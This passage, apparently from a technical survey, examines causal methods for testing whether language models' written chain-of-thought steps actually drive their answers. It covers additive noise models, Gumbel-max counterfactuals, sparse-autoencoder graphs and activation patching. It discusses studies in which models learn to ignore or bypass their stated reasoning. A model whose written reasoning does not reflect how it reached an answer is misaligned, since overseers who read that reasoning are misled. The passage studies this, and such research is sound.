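Redundant steps cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model gets an intermediate result right half the time and writes it twice, as R₁ and R₂, so that R₂ always repeats R₁. The final answer is right if at least one line is right. The table compares this with the parity example, in bits.

| Information about the answer | Parity | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| From R₁ alone | 0 | 1 |
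| From R₁ once R₂ is known | 1 | 0 |
| From R₁ and R₂ together | 1 | 1 |

When two reasoning steps are copies of each other, each predicts the answer perfectly on its own but adds nothing once we know the other. A program that tests each step while holding the other fixed will classify both as dispensable. If it removes one and then tests again, it will keep the other, but which one it keeps is arbitrary.

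Editing one line at a time also makes both lines look dispensable, as in the earlier tests that deleted single sentences. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines sufficiency for a whole chain of reasoning and necessity for a single step. By these definitions, the two lines together are sufficient for the right answer, but neither is necessary. The score that Zhao and colleagues use would give the second line 0.5, because altering it changes nothing when the first line is intact and reverses the answer when the first line is wrong.

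Redundancy of this kind has affected published comparisons. Some researchers shorten a model's reasoning by keeping only the tokens that a scoring method rates as important, then give the model the shortened text and check its accuracy. Papamichalis and Ruane found that between a quarter and a half of the accuracy in their own tests came from the model copying an answer that the remaining text restated. Once they removed the restatements, no scoring method did better than keeping a random continuous block of text.

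### Which rule a model learns

The R-reader and the Q-reader are inventions, but researchers have trained small models in which either rule could have developed. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, used arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Each training example has a prompt, one intermediate step and an answer, such as

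2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model can work out the answer from the intermediate step with one operation, or from the prompt with two. Wang, Alazali and Zhong controlled how reliable each source was. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the first two numbers in the prompt with a random one, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the first number in the step. The training data always gave the answer to the original problem. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million such examples.

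Without noise, the training data are like the coin transcripts with e = 0. A model could predict them perfectly by using the step, the prompt or both. To find out which rule the models had learned, the researchers replaced the number in the step with a random one. The models' preferred answers almost always changed, so the models were using the written step.

The training data didn't require this, and the researchers attribute it to a bias towards simpler rules. Two further experiments support that explanation. When the researchers made the prompt harder, so that skipping the step would take three operations, models kept using the step at higher noise levels. They also swapped the two expressions, so that the model saw the simpler one first and then wrote the longer one. The model still answered from the simpler expression, without using the one it had just written. An expression's ease of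 use therefore mattered more than whether it came immediately before the answer.

With noise, the models' reliance on the step depended on how reliable it was compared with the prompt. For each level of prompt noise, models used the step until its noise level, ε₂, passed a threshold, and then their reliance on it fell sharply. They still used a step slightly less reliable than the prompt, presumably because it was easier to use.

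The rule could also change during training. With ε₁ at 0.01 and ε₂ at 0.1, a model first learned to read the step and reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Then, for a period, it spread its predictions almost evenly over all the numbers whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Finally it switched to reading the prompt, and accuracy rose to about 99 per cent. With both noise levels at 0.1, training ended in the intermediate period.

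Even at the same noise level, models trained on different random samples from the same distribution changed rules at different times, and some ended up with different rules. Someone who knew exactly how the training data were generated would still have had to test the finished model to find out which rule it used.

In the noisy experiments, the models' own transcripts were also informative. A model trained on steps with errors sometimes writes errors itself when sampled at a temperature of 1, as in this study. The researchers measured how often a model reached the right answer after writing a wrong step, and this share rose at about the same thresholds as the edit-based measure. Noise in the training data therefore made the model easier to study by observation, although too much noise also taught it to ignore its reasoning.

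One further result is less convincing because the experiment can't separate a model that skips the intermediate step from one that uses it and gets the same answer. The researchers changed the format to (a − b) × c → d × c, modulo 38, and compared ordinary prompts with prompts where c was 0, 2 or 19. These values make an answer of 0 more likely, which offers a shortcut, and the researchers conclude that models rely less on the step when a shortcut is available. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so no edit to d should change it. If c is 19, a random d gives the original answer half the time. If the three values are equally common, a model that always used the step would keep its answer after about 52 per cent of edits, compared with about 8 per cent over all values of c.

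The models are tiny and were trained only to predict the next token, and Wang, Alazali and Zhong leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their suggestion that long fine-tuning on written reasoning may teach larger models to skip steps is therefore a hypothesis. The noise-free result is more secure because it doesn't depend on model size. Several rules can fit the same transcripts perfectly, and only an edit showed which one the model had learned.

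## How far additive noise fits tokens

When several causal rules fit the same transcripts, an investigator who can't edit the text has to make assumptions to rule some out. A common assumption for numerical data is additive noise. A token isn't a number, so it is unclear what adding noise to one would mean.

### Addition on the integers and on a cycle

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, give two definitions for discrete variables. Both keep the usual equation,

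Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

In the integer version, X, Y and N are whole numbers and f can be any function. In the cyclic version, addition wraps around after m values, as hours do on a clock. This version suits variables such as months or wind directions.

As with continuous variables, the equation usually holds in only one direction. Suppose X is 0, 1, 2 or 3, N is 0 or 1, and Y = X + N. If Y is 0, X must be 0, but if Y is 2, X can be 1 or 2. The noise in a backward model would have one possible value when Y is 0 and two when Y is 2, so it couldn't be independent of Y.

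If X or Y has finitely many possible values, an integer model fits in both directions only in very special cases. The values of X must split into blocks that are shifted copies of each other, with the same relative probabilities. The function f must be constant within each block, and no value of Y can come from more than one block. For example, suppose X can be 0, 1, 10 or 11, f is 0 for the first two and 100 for the last two, and N is 0 or 1. Y is then enough to identify which pair X is in, but not which member of the pair it is. If the odds between the members are the same in both pairs, the backward model also fits.

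Peters and colleagues find the causal direction as they do for continuous data, by fitting the model in both directions and testing the residuals. If both directions fit, or neither does, the result is undecided. On 1,000 random integer models with 1,000 samples each, the method found the right direction in 89.9 per cent of cases, and the rest were undecided. On cyclic models it was right about 95 per cent of the time.

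The cyclic version has more exceptions. Both directions fit if the noise is uniform, because Y is then independent of X. They also fit if X is uniform and f is a one-to-one function of the form ax + b. Peters and colleagues conjectured that the direction is always identifiable if f is not constant and X, Y and N all vary but none is uniform.

Suzuki, Inazumi and colleagues (2014), in *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model*, give exact conditions for both directions to fit when the function is one-to-one and X can take every value. If the number of values is prime, both directions fit if and only if X is uniform, the noise is uniform or there is no noise. If that number is a power of a prime and the noise can take every value, both directions fit if and only if X or the noise is uniform.

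One of their four-value cases disproves the conjecture. Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Let N be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, and let Y = X + N modulo 4. Y is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. For every value of Y, X equals Y − 1 with probability 0.7 and Y − 3 with probability 0.3 (also modulo 4), so the noise is also independent in the backward model. None of the three variables is uniform.

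These results don't cover the ten digits, because 10 is not a power of a prime. Six isn't either, and for six values Suzuki and colleagues found a case in which both directions fit even though neither X nor the noise is uniform and the noise can take every value.

The earlier coin example is a cyclic model with two values, because the reasoning copies heads or tails from the prompt with a fixed error probability e. But heads and tails are equally likely in the prompt, so the model fits equally well in reverse. We know the prompt came first only from the order in which the text was written.

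### Tokens have no natural numbering

Each token has an ID number, but a token with a higher number isn't greater in any useful sense. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery for Categorical Data via Classification with Optimal Label Permutation*, Ni (2022) makes this objection to additive noise for categories in general, calling the size of the categories' numerical values "arbitrary and meaningless".

The choice of numbering can decide whether the model fits. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with these probabilities, in per cent, after two different pieces of reasoning:

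| Reasoning | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 70 | 15 | 10 |

If we number the options alphabetically, the second row is the first row moved one place to the right, so a cyclic additive noise model (ANM) fits. If we number them in the order A, B, D, C, the rows become 70, 15, 5, 10 and 5, 70, 10, 15. The probabilities are the same, but no shift turns one row into the other, so the model no longer fits. Four options have three essentially different cyclic orders, and ten have 181,440.

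The integer version fails under every numbering if each token has some chance of appearing in every context. The probabilities after different contexts would have to be shifted copies of each other, but any nonzero shift would move some tokens outside the vocabulary's range, so the context could have no effect. The cyclic version avoids this problem because it wraps around, and a sampler that excludes unlikely tokens could also avoid it.

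### A test based on entropy

In a cyclic ANM,

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(N = y − f(x)).

Each row of the table of P(Y | X) is therefore the noise distribution moved along by f(x) places. This changes which token has which probability, but not the list of probabilities. Entropy depends only on that list, so it must be the same in every context:

H(Y | X = x) = H(N) for every x.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after one context, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 after another. The entropies are about 0.57 and 1.49 bits, so no cyclic ANM fits, however we number the tokens.

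Equal entropies don't guarantee that the additive noise model fits. The two rows for options A to D have the same entropy under any numbering, but the model fits under only some numberings. A stricter test is to sort each row from largest to smallest and check that the sorted rows are identical, but the A to D example passes that test too.

Real reasoning is very unlikely to pass this test. Wang and colleagues found that entropy varies widely from token to token on mathematics competition problems. Their figures combine many positions, and a causal model could give each position its own noise. But the 500th token may fall inside a formula in one run and start a new line of argument in another, so entropy will also vary between runs at the same position.

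Leaving out connectives such as "however" might not help. Papamichalis and Ruane construct an example in which the entropy of the content alone is 0.08 nats at one position and 1.34 nats at another.

An investigator could make the entropies equal by using a different temperature in each context, but this would change the model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at high-entropy positions, scores fell significantly. Raising it at the other positions could produce nonsense. At temperature 0, every row passes the test because its entropy is zero, but that leaves no noise to learn from.

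A small sample of transcripts can hide a poor fit. Peters and colleagues tested whether the sex of abalones, a kind of sea snail, affects their length. With 1,000 animals, the model in which sex affects length had a p-value of 0.17, so they accepted it. As they added more animals, up to 4,177, the p-values for this correct direction fell below any reasonable threshold. They still preferred it because the p-values for the reverse direction fell much faster. Someone who can read exact token probabilities in effect has an unlimited sample, so they will detect even a slight misfit.

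One pattern fits additive noise however the tokens are numbered. Each context has one favoured token with probability p, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. Peters and colleagues suggest using this pattern for unordered categories. For example, a model doing addition might write the correct digit 91 per cent of the time and each of the nine wrong digits 1 per cent of the time.

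Actual errors are unlikely to be so regular. In column addition, a forgotten carry makes the digit one too small, but only when there is something to carry, so the noise depends on the digits being added. If the model writes the right digit 99 per cent of the time without a carry and 90 per cent with one, additive noise doesn't fit, even though column addition naturally uses a cycle of ten.

### Adding noise to the scores

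A language model does have a description in which independent noise is added to something. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, and Chatzi and colleagues both use the Gumbel-max model. The network computes a score s_w(x) for each token w from the preceding text x. The sampler adds a separate random number U_w to each score, drawn from a fixed bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the highest total:

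Y = the token w with the largest s_w(x) + U_w.

This gives exactly the network's token probabilities. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 90 per cent to "3" and 10 per cent to "5", and we use their logarithms, −0.11 and −2.30, as scores. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are 0.09 and −0.80, so the model outputs "3". If they are −0.5 and 2.0, the totals are −0.61 and −0.30, so it outputs "5".

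The totals follow an ANM, because the noise has the same distribution in every context. The entropy of the chosen token can still vary, because noise is less likely to change which token is chosen when the best score has a large lead. In the earlier example with three tokens, the best score leads the next by about 2.9 in the first context and 0.5 in the second.

However, a transcript shows only which token was sampled. If the model wrote "3", we know that the random number for "5" minus the one for "3" was less than 2.2, but infinitely many pairs satisfy that. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* points out, the mechanism isn't invertible, so we can't recover the noise uniquely. Methods based on additive noise can't be applied here because they need the residuals to test whether the noise is independent of the cause.

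A post-nonlinear model applies a second function g to the sum, so that Y = g(f(X) + N). Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, note that the theorem for identifying the causal direction in such a model requires g to be invertible. Taking the maximum isn't invertible, so that theorem doesn't apply either.

A Gumbel-max model with unrestricted scores fits any table of positive probabilities, because we can set s_w(x) = ln P(w | x). We can do the same for P(X | Y), so the model always fits in both directions. Ni makes the equivalent point that multinomial regression, which turns scores into probabilities in the same way, is just another way of writing the joint distribution of two categorical variables.

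### What the sampling mechanism can change

Ravfogel and colleagues explain that the choice between sampling mechanisms with the same token probabilities affects only counterfactuals, not correlations or the effects of interventions. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and the model writes B. We then edit the earlier text, which changes the probabilities to 48, 48 and 4 per cent. Whether the model would still have written B depends on the sampling mechanism.

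Under the Gumbel-max model, a run that wrote B before the edit would always write B after it, because B beat A when their scores were equal, those scores are still equal, and C has fallen further behind. But a simpler sampler might draw one random number between 0 and 1 and write A if it is below 0.40, B if it is between 0.40 and 0.80, and C otherwise. After the edit, it writes A for any number below 0.48. A fifth of the runs that originally gave B had a number between 0.40 and 0.48, so they would now give A. Both samplers write B in 48 per cent of all runs after the edit.

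The Gumbel-max model therefore adds no evidence on whether the reasoning (R) affects the probability of an answer (A). It matters only for questions about a single run, such as whether the language model would still have reached 1167737 if one digit had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used to model human choice. They also show that if a sampler adds independent noise to the scores, only Gumbel noise reproduces the usual token probabilities.

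Chatzi and colleagues make such counterfactuals possible by saving the state of the random number generator at each token and reusing it after an edit. The program matches the noise to positions in the text, so if the new text has an extra word, the later noise no longer lines up with the same words.

Reusing noise also favours the original token even when its meaning has changed. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Favouring "2" therefore pushes a cautious agent towards a reckless action. To avoid this, the paper's method carries over a description of the action, such as whether it was cautious, instead of the token.

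Ravfogel and colleagues used counterfactuals to look for side effects of changing a model. They found, for example, that interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated text. Counterfactuals suit this task because they compare what the original and changed models would write with the same noise.

### Additive effects are a separate assumption

An equation can have additive noise without additive effects. If A = Q × R + N, the noise (N) is additive, but the effect of the reasoning (R) on the answer (A) depends on the question (Q). Effects can also be additive when the noise isn't. If the log-odds of a right answer equal a term for Q plus a term for R, the effects are additive in the log-odds, but the sampled answer isn't a function of Q and R plus independent noise.

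Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that some transformers can't represent additive effects. They consider a transformer that sorts texts into two classes, and write F for its log-odds. In an additive model, each token t_i contributes a weight that may depend on its position i:

F(t₁, …, t_n) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + w_n(t_n).

Their proposition is that no single-layer transformer satisfies this equation for every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens, unless all tokens after the first have zero weight.

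The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Attention takes an average of the tokens' representations, with weights that add up to 1. The average of identical representations is the same however many there are, so the output doesn't change. An additive model would have to add another weight for each repetition. The argument extends to several layers.

This proof leaves out positional embeddings, which most real transformers use to represent each token's position. With them, a network could in theory distinguish between the repeated texts, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging. They trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts with exactly additive log-odds. The models gave almost constant outputs on texts that repeated "perfect", whereas simpler networks without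 attention learned the additive pattern well.

The proof also depends on comparing texts of different lengths, because if all the texts have the same length, an average is the sum divided by a constant. The result therefore applies more to experiments that delete sentences than to those that replace "3" with "5" and keep the length the same. The result also concerns exact equality for all texts, so an additive model could still be a good approximation for small changes to one text.

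As an alternative, they give each token a value v and an importance s:

F = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j)).

If two tokens have values of 2 and −1 and are equally important, F is 0.5. Repeating the first token raises F to 1, and repeating it again raises F to 1.25, so each repetition adds less. When the researchers removed up to ten random words from real reviews, this model predicted the output with up to 70 per cent less error than its closest competitor.

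Additive scores can still rank words well. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each word one additive score. In a test that deleted the most influential words first, it did as well on average as the best version of the new model. An investigator who only wants to know which words matter most may not need a model that predicts the size of each effect.

### The closest test on chains of thought

There seems to be no published test of additive noise models on chains of thought. The nearest is the work of Wei and colleagues, which assumes additive effects. For each sentence t in a transcript, they write

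average log-probability of t's tokens = γ_t + Σ_τ β_τt I_τ + u_t,

where I_τ is 1 if the earlier sentence τ is present and 0 if they have deleted it. The question has similar terms. Because the model and text are fixed, the network gives the same log-probability every time. The term u_t is therefore what the linear equation gets wrong, whereas N in an ANM stands for chance.

The standard version deletes one sentence at a time, so it can't test whether the effects of deleting several sentences add up. The equation can fit every measurement exactly if each coefficient equals the drop after one deletion. If two sentences repeat the same result, deleting either one may have no effect, and the equation will then predict that deleting both has no effect, even if it does.

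A second version also deletes random pairs of sentences, which can reveal such interactions. This improved the results only slightly. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, for example, the evaluation score rose from 166.6 to 168.0. But the score measures how well a method ranks the earlier sentences, so a good score doesn't show that the equation predicts the combined effect of several deletions. Wei and colleagues list the limits of linear equations as a weakness.

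The approach is still useful for describing a transcript. It generally ranked sentences better than a method that masks one sentence at a time, and much better than asking language models to rank them. Its scores also suggest that the question's influence is strong at the start of the reasoning, weakens, and then recovers in the middle to late stages. Wei and colleagues interpret this as models checking their answers against the question, but have not tested that explanation.

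### Where additivity might help

Additive noise is most plausible when both the intermediate result and the answer are quantities. Suppose a model estimates a city's population and then the number of schools it needs. The answer could be a smooth function of the population estimate plus an error, and an investigator could test whether the residuals are independent of that estimate. If larger estimates come with larger errors, taking logarithms may help. Exact arithmetic is less suitable because its errors come in jumps. Getting a digit of 1167737 wrong by 2 changes the number by 20 in the tens place and by 2,000 in the thousands place.

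Since we already know the direction, the main benefit of a good fit would be detecting an arrow with less data. Suppose R and A are single digits, the question is fixed and we have 1,000 transcripts. A full table of A given R has 81 more free probabilities than a model without the arrow, and the BIC penalty for them is about 280 nats. With cyclic additive noise, the arrow adds only a value of f for each of the ten digits, which takes about 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 nats to describe. We could therefore detect the arrow with about 0.023 nats of shared information per transcript instead of 0.28. If the model fits badly, though, it will capture less of that information and may miss the arrow.

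Replacing tokens with their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network, doesn't make additive noise fit. Embeddings can be added, but there are only finitely many for a sampled token to have. Under additive noise, changing the context would shift all the possible embeddings by the same vector. If every token is possible in every context, the shifted set must be the same as the original. For a finite set, that requires a shift of zero, so again the context would have no effect.

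The log-odds of an answer are continuous, so they avoid this problem. But the network computes them deterministically from the full text, so an additive noise model fits trivially, with N = 0. If we record only part of the text, the rest may look like noise, but we can't assume it is independent of the recorded part, because it can influence both that part and the answer.

We can still ask whether the effects of Q and R on the log-odds L are additive. For two questions and two pieces of reasoning, they are additive if

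L(q, r) − L(q, r′) = L(q′, r) − L(q′, r′).

Suppose better reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 90 to 98 per cent on an easy question and from 15.5 to 50 per cent on a hard one. The gains are 8 and 34.5 percentage points, but both raise the log-odds by about 1.7, so the effects are additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. To test for additivity, an investigator usually has to place reasoning under a question it wasn't written for, which is an off-policy edit.

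### Methods for categories

Some methods for discrete data don't require each row to have the same entropy. Ni's model assumes that the values of the effect have a useful order and learns that order from the data. For example, it might order sports as gymnastics, boxing, then volleyball to predict someone's sport from their height, but a different order might work better for predicting it from their strength. The model then uses ordinal regression, which we can think of as adding noise to a hidden number and dividing the result into bands.

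When each variable has ten possible values, Ni's model needs 26 parameters to describe the effect given the cause, compared with 90 for multinomial regression. This restriction makes the direction identifiable in almost all cases with more than two categories and no hidden common cause. If the direction is already known, having fewer parameters could make an arrow easier to detect, as with additive noise. But a single order of the values would have to work for every context, which may be reasonable for a few possible answers and is much less plausible for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

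Compton, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic Causal Inference*, prefer the causal direction that needs the least randomness. They write Y = f(X, E), with E independent of X, and look for the E with the lowest entropy. For the rows (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), an E with five values is enough. The values have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy of E is about 1.79 bits. In the first context, the first three values give the first token, the fourth gives the second token and the fifth gives the third. In the second context, the first value gives the first token, the second gives the second and the last three give the third.

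They prove that this method finds the right direction with high probability if the variables have many possible values, the true noise has very low entropy and f is random. It also outperformed discrete ANMs in their simulations. But a question and its reasoning don't fit these assumptions well. A model can write thousands of different texts in response to one question, and each text usually reveals what the question was. Generating R from Q therefore takes much more randomness than generating Q from R, which takes almost none. As a result, the method would tend to conclude that the reasoning caused the question.

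Chalupka and colleagues instead assume that the distribution of the cause, and the distribution of the effect given each value of the cause, are drawn independently, with all distributions equally likely. They then calculate which causal direction makes the observed probabilities more likely. Even when these assumptions hold, the method is wrong about 40 per cent of the time for yes-or-no variables, but less than 0.1 per cent for variables with ten values. If the distributions are drawn in some other way, the method can be wrong every time.

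For yes-or-no variables, the rule treats the variable closer to an even split as the effect. In the earlier log of easy and hard questions, the reasoning is correct in 60 per cent of cases and the answer in 67.5 per cent. The rule would therefore slightly favour the answer as the cause of the reasoning, although the reasoning came first and neither affects the other.

Their work on hidden common causes is more relevant when the direction is known. They trained a neural network on simulated distributions to distinguish a direct effect from a common cause, which is the distinction we want to make for this log. But a common cause can produce any joint distribution of R and A, so the network can only estimate which explanation is more likely under the simulation's assumptions. An investigator who can ask the model the same question repeatedly doesn't have to rely on those assumptions.

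## Which variables to use: tokens, sentences or internal features

To find out whether a model's reasoning (R) affects its answer (A), an investigator must choose which variables to use. The investigator can divide the transcript into thousands of tokens or a hundred or so sentences, or treat it as one block of text, and can also use the internal activations of the network that wrote it. This choice can determine whether the causal graph has an arrow from R to A.

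### From tokens to a single block of text

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al.) studied reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A graph with 4,208 tokens as nodes has about 8.9 million possible arrows from earlier tokens to later ones. Nearly all of these arrows probably exist, because the network computes each token from all the earlier ones, and changing any earlier token will usually shift the probabilities a little. At the token level, therefore, only the sizes of the effects are informative.

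A graph of 144 sentences has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 possible forward arrows. If none of them existed, testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 515 false arrows. A graph of just Q, R and A needs only one test for R → A, but it can't show whether the answer depends on every line of the reasoning or on a single one.

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. To find links between sentences, they blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the later tokens changed. The text in between stayed the same, so this measures direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

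These effects are direct only in a graph whose variables are written sentences. Blocking attention also changes the activations at the sentences in between, so part of the effect would be indirect in a graph that included those activations.

Sentences are harder to use as variables when the data are many transcripts, because sentence 13 may be a plan in one transcript and a calculation in another. To pool the transcripts, an investigator has to match sentences by meaning.

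### When one idea has several wordings

Grouping sentences by meaning can hide an effect. Suppose a model adding 625126 and 542611 writes a line of working for the tens column. When that line is correct, it is in figures half the time and in words half the time. The model gets the total right in 90 per cent of runs after correct figures and 30 per cent after correct words, an average of 60 per cent. After an incorrect line, it also gets the total right in 60 per cent of runs, whatever the wording. An algorithm that records only whether the line is correct will therefore find no dependence between the line and the total.

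Grouping can also create a dependence. If the model mostly writes correct lines in numerals and incorrect ones in words, and only that choice affects the total, correctness will appear to matter, as it did in the example with "Clearly" and "Hmm".

In the case where grouping hides the effect, setting the line to "correct" could produce a success rate of 90 or 30 per cent, depending on how the experimenter writes it. Spirtes and Scheines describe the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their example, a medium total means an 80 per cent risk of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 10 per cent if LDL is low and HDL is high. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single risk figure and would not show that another drug could produce the same total with a very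 different risk.

Discovery algorithms can also conclude less when they allow for this ambiguity. In the cholesterol example with four measured variables, an algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations can rule out an effect for six of the twelve ordered pairs, but only for two without that assumption.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the linear case. If a total is the sum of several components, the effect of raising it by one is

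Σ_j β_j d_j, where Σ_j d_j = 1.

Here β_j is the effect of component j, and d_j is the share of the increase that goes to it. Suppose each extra sentence of checking raises a model's score by 2 points and each extra digression lowers it by 1. Adding one sentence to the reasoning then changes the score by 2, −1 or something in between, so the effect of longer reasoning is undefined until someone specifies what the extra sentences contain. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about an aggregate depends on a rule for dividing the increase among its components, even if nobody states it.

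Aggregating variables can even make the causal direction ambiguous. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ influences Y₁ while Y₂ influences X₂. Whether the average of the Xs causes the average of the Ys, or the reverse, then depends on which actions are available. A similar ambiguity can arise in a transcript if an early doubt prompts a calculation and the calculation prompts another doubt. The total amounts of doubt and calculation then have no causal order, even though the individual sentences do.

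Whether an action changes only one variable also depends on which other variables are in the description, as Spirtes stresses in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Replacing "3" with "5" in the tens line changes one variable in a graph of tokens. If the variables are instead whether the line is correct and whether it agrees with the next line, the same edit may change both.

This problem is easier to check in a language model than in the cholesterol example, because all the wordings are visible. An investigator can write the same idea in several ways and compare the probability of the answer after each. If the probabilities agree, grouping those wordings is harmless for studying that answer. Grouping them may still hide differences in other effects, since two wordings can lead to the same answer but different next sentences.

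### Learning a graph of internal concepts

Researchers can avoid grouping wordings by hand if they use features of the model's activations as variables. A sparse autoencoder can supply these features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to learn a causal graph of such features. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests. For each question, they averaged the activations in layer 12 over all the tokens, and their autoencoder described the average with 13 active features out of 256. They kept the 64 features that were active most often and looked for weights W such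 that

C ≈ CW.

Each row of C contains the feature values for one question, and a nonzero weight W_ij represents an arrow from feature i to feature j. One penalty limits the number of arrows and another prevents loops. The three graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, or 11 to 13 per cent of the maximum of 2,016 for a loop-free graph of 64 variables.

The equation models each feature as a weighted sum of its causes plus an error, so it assumes that effects are additive. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are highly nonlinear. The autoencoder may also create dependences between features, because exactly 13 can be active at once, so one can become active only if another becomes inactive.

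The data contain no causal order. Averaging over tokens removes the order of the text, and using a single layer removes the order of computation. The learner has to choose directions by how well they fit, and this depends on the units. Suppose features X and Y have mean squares of 1 and 4, and their product averages 1. Leaving aside the penalty on arrows, the total squared error is

X → Y: 1 + (4 − 1²/1) = 4
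Y → X: 4 + (1 − 1²/4) = 4.75

so the learner prefers X → Y. If we divide every value of Y by 4, the errors become about 1.19 and 1.00, and it prefers Y → X.

Neither direction can be right for these features, because when GPT-2 processes a question, it computes layer 12 from layer 11, and the features in layer 12 don't influence one another. Any dependence between them must come from the question, from earlier layers or from the autoencoder. The model also hadn't generated any reasoning, so at best the graph describes how it represents questions.

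Meherab and colleagues checked their graphs with an intervention score. They set one feature to zero, calculated the average change in the features it points to, and divided that by the change for a randomly chosen feature. Features with many outgoing arrows scored 5.65 on average, compared with 3.38 for features chosen by variance, 2.48 for features chosen by activation size, and 1.03 for features chosen at random.

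But they calculated these changes from CW, without rerunning GPT-2. In that equation, setting a feature to zero changes each of its effects by the feature's value times the weight of the arrow connecting them. The score therefore measures how large the fitted weights are, whether or not they represent causes.

The comparison is also biased towards features with many arrows. A random feature often has no outgoing arrows, so its effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap of 10. If half the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the chosen ones, the score would be (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues note that many ratios reach the cap and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows. A real test would involve setting the feature to zero inside GPT-2 and looking for changes in later layers.

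In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the model's internal computation. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with networks that use sparse features, and traced how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The order of the layers and tokens fixes the direction of every arrow. A classifier using only the structure of these graphs detected wrong arithmetic steps with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On GSM8K, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.63.

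These graphs describe a modified model, which may not compute exactly as the original does. They also don't show whether the stated reasoning drives the answer, because a model can write a correct step and then ignore it.

### Swapping the activations behind the text

Activation patching can test whether the text carries the computation. *Bypassing the Rationale* takes the activations at the reasoning tokens and replaces them, one layer at a time, with activations from a run without reasoning. If the log-probability of the reference answer falls by Δ_R, and by Δ_C when the same number of other tokens are patched, the CoT Mediation Index is

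(Δ_R − Δ_C) / (Δ_R + Δ_C).

The index is zero if this value is negative or if both drops are tiny. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an index of 0.5.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, the average over all layers ranged from zero for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a small Phi model that routes tokens through different sub-networks. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, a difference the paper attributes to training for reasoning. However, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical entries in every column, which suggests a copying error.

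The index can be low even when the model used the text, because the model may have read the reasoning in an early layer and moved the information to other tokens, where a later patch can't remove it. The paper acknowledges this.

The prompts limit the conclusions further. The StrategyQA experiment used 20 questions, and the "reasoning" consisted of facts and intermediate questions from the data set, not text the model had written. In the TruthfulQA prompts, the answer immediately followed "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning in between. The near-zero scores on that test therefore can't show that models bypass their reasoning.

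In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched sparse features instead of whole activations, using GSM8K problems and two Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger model, inserting features from a CoT prompt into a run with a plain prompt made the correct answer more likely. In the smaller one, it did not reliably help and sometimes hurt.

Chen and colleagues use "CoT prompt" to mean one with three worked examples before the problem. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they say that their method doesn't trace effects through the reasoning. The experiment shows that worked examples can change the model's state in a useful way. But features chosen at random often helped more than those that differed most between the prompts, so the experiment gives little reason to credit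 particular concepts for the improvement. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so features with the same number may represent different concepts.

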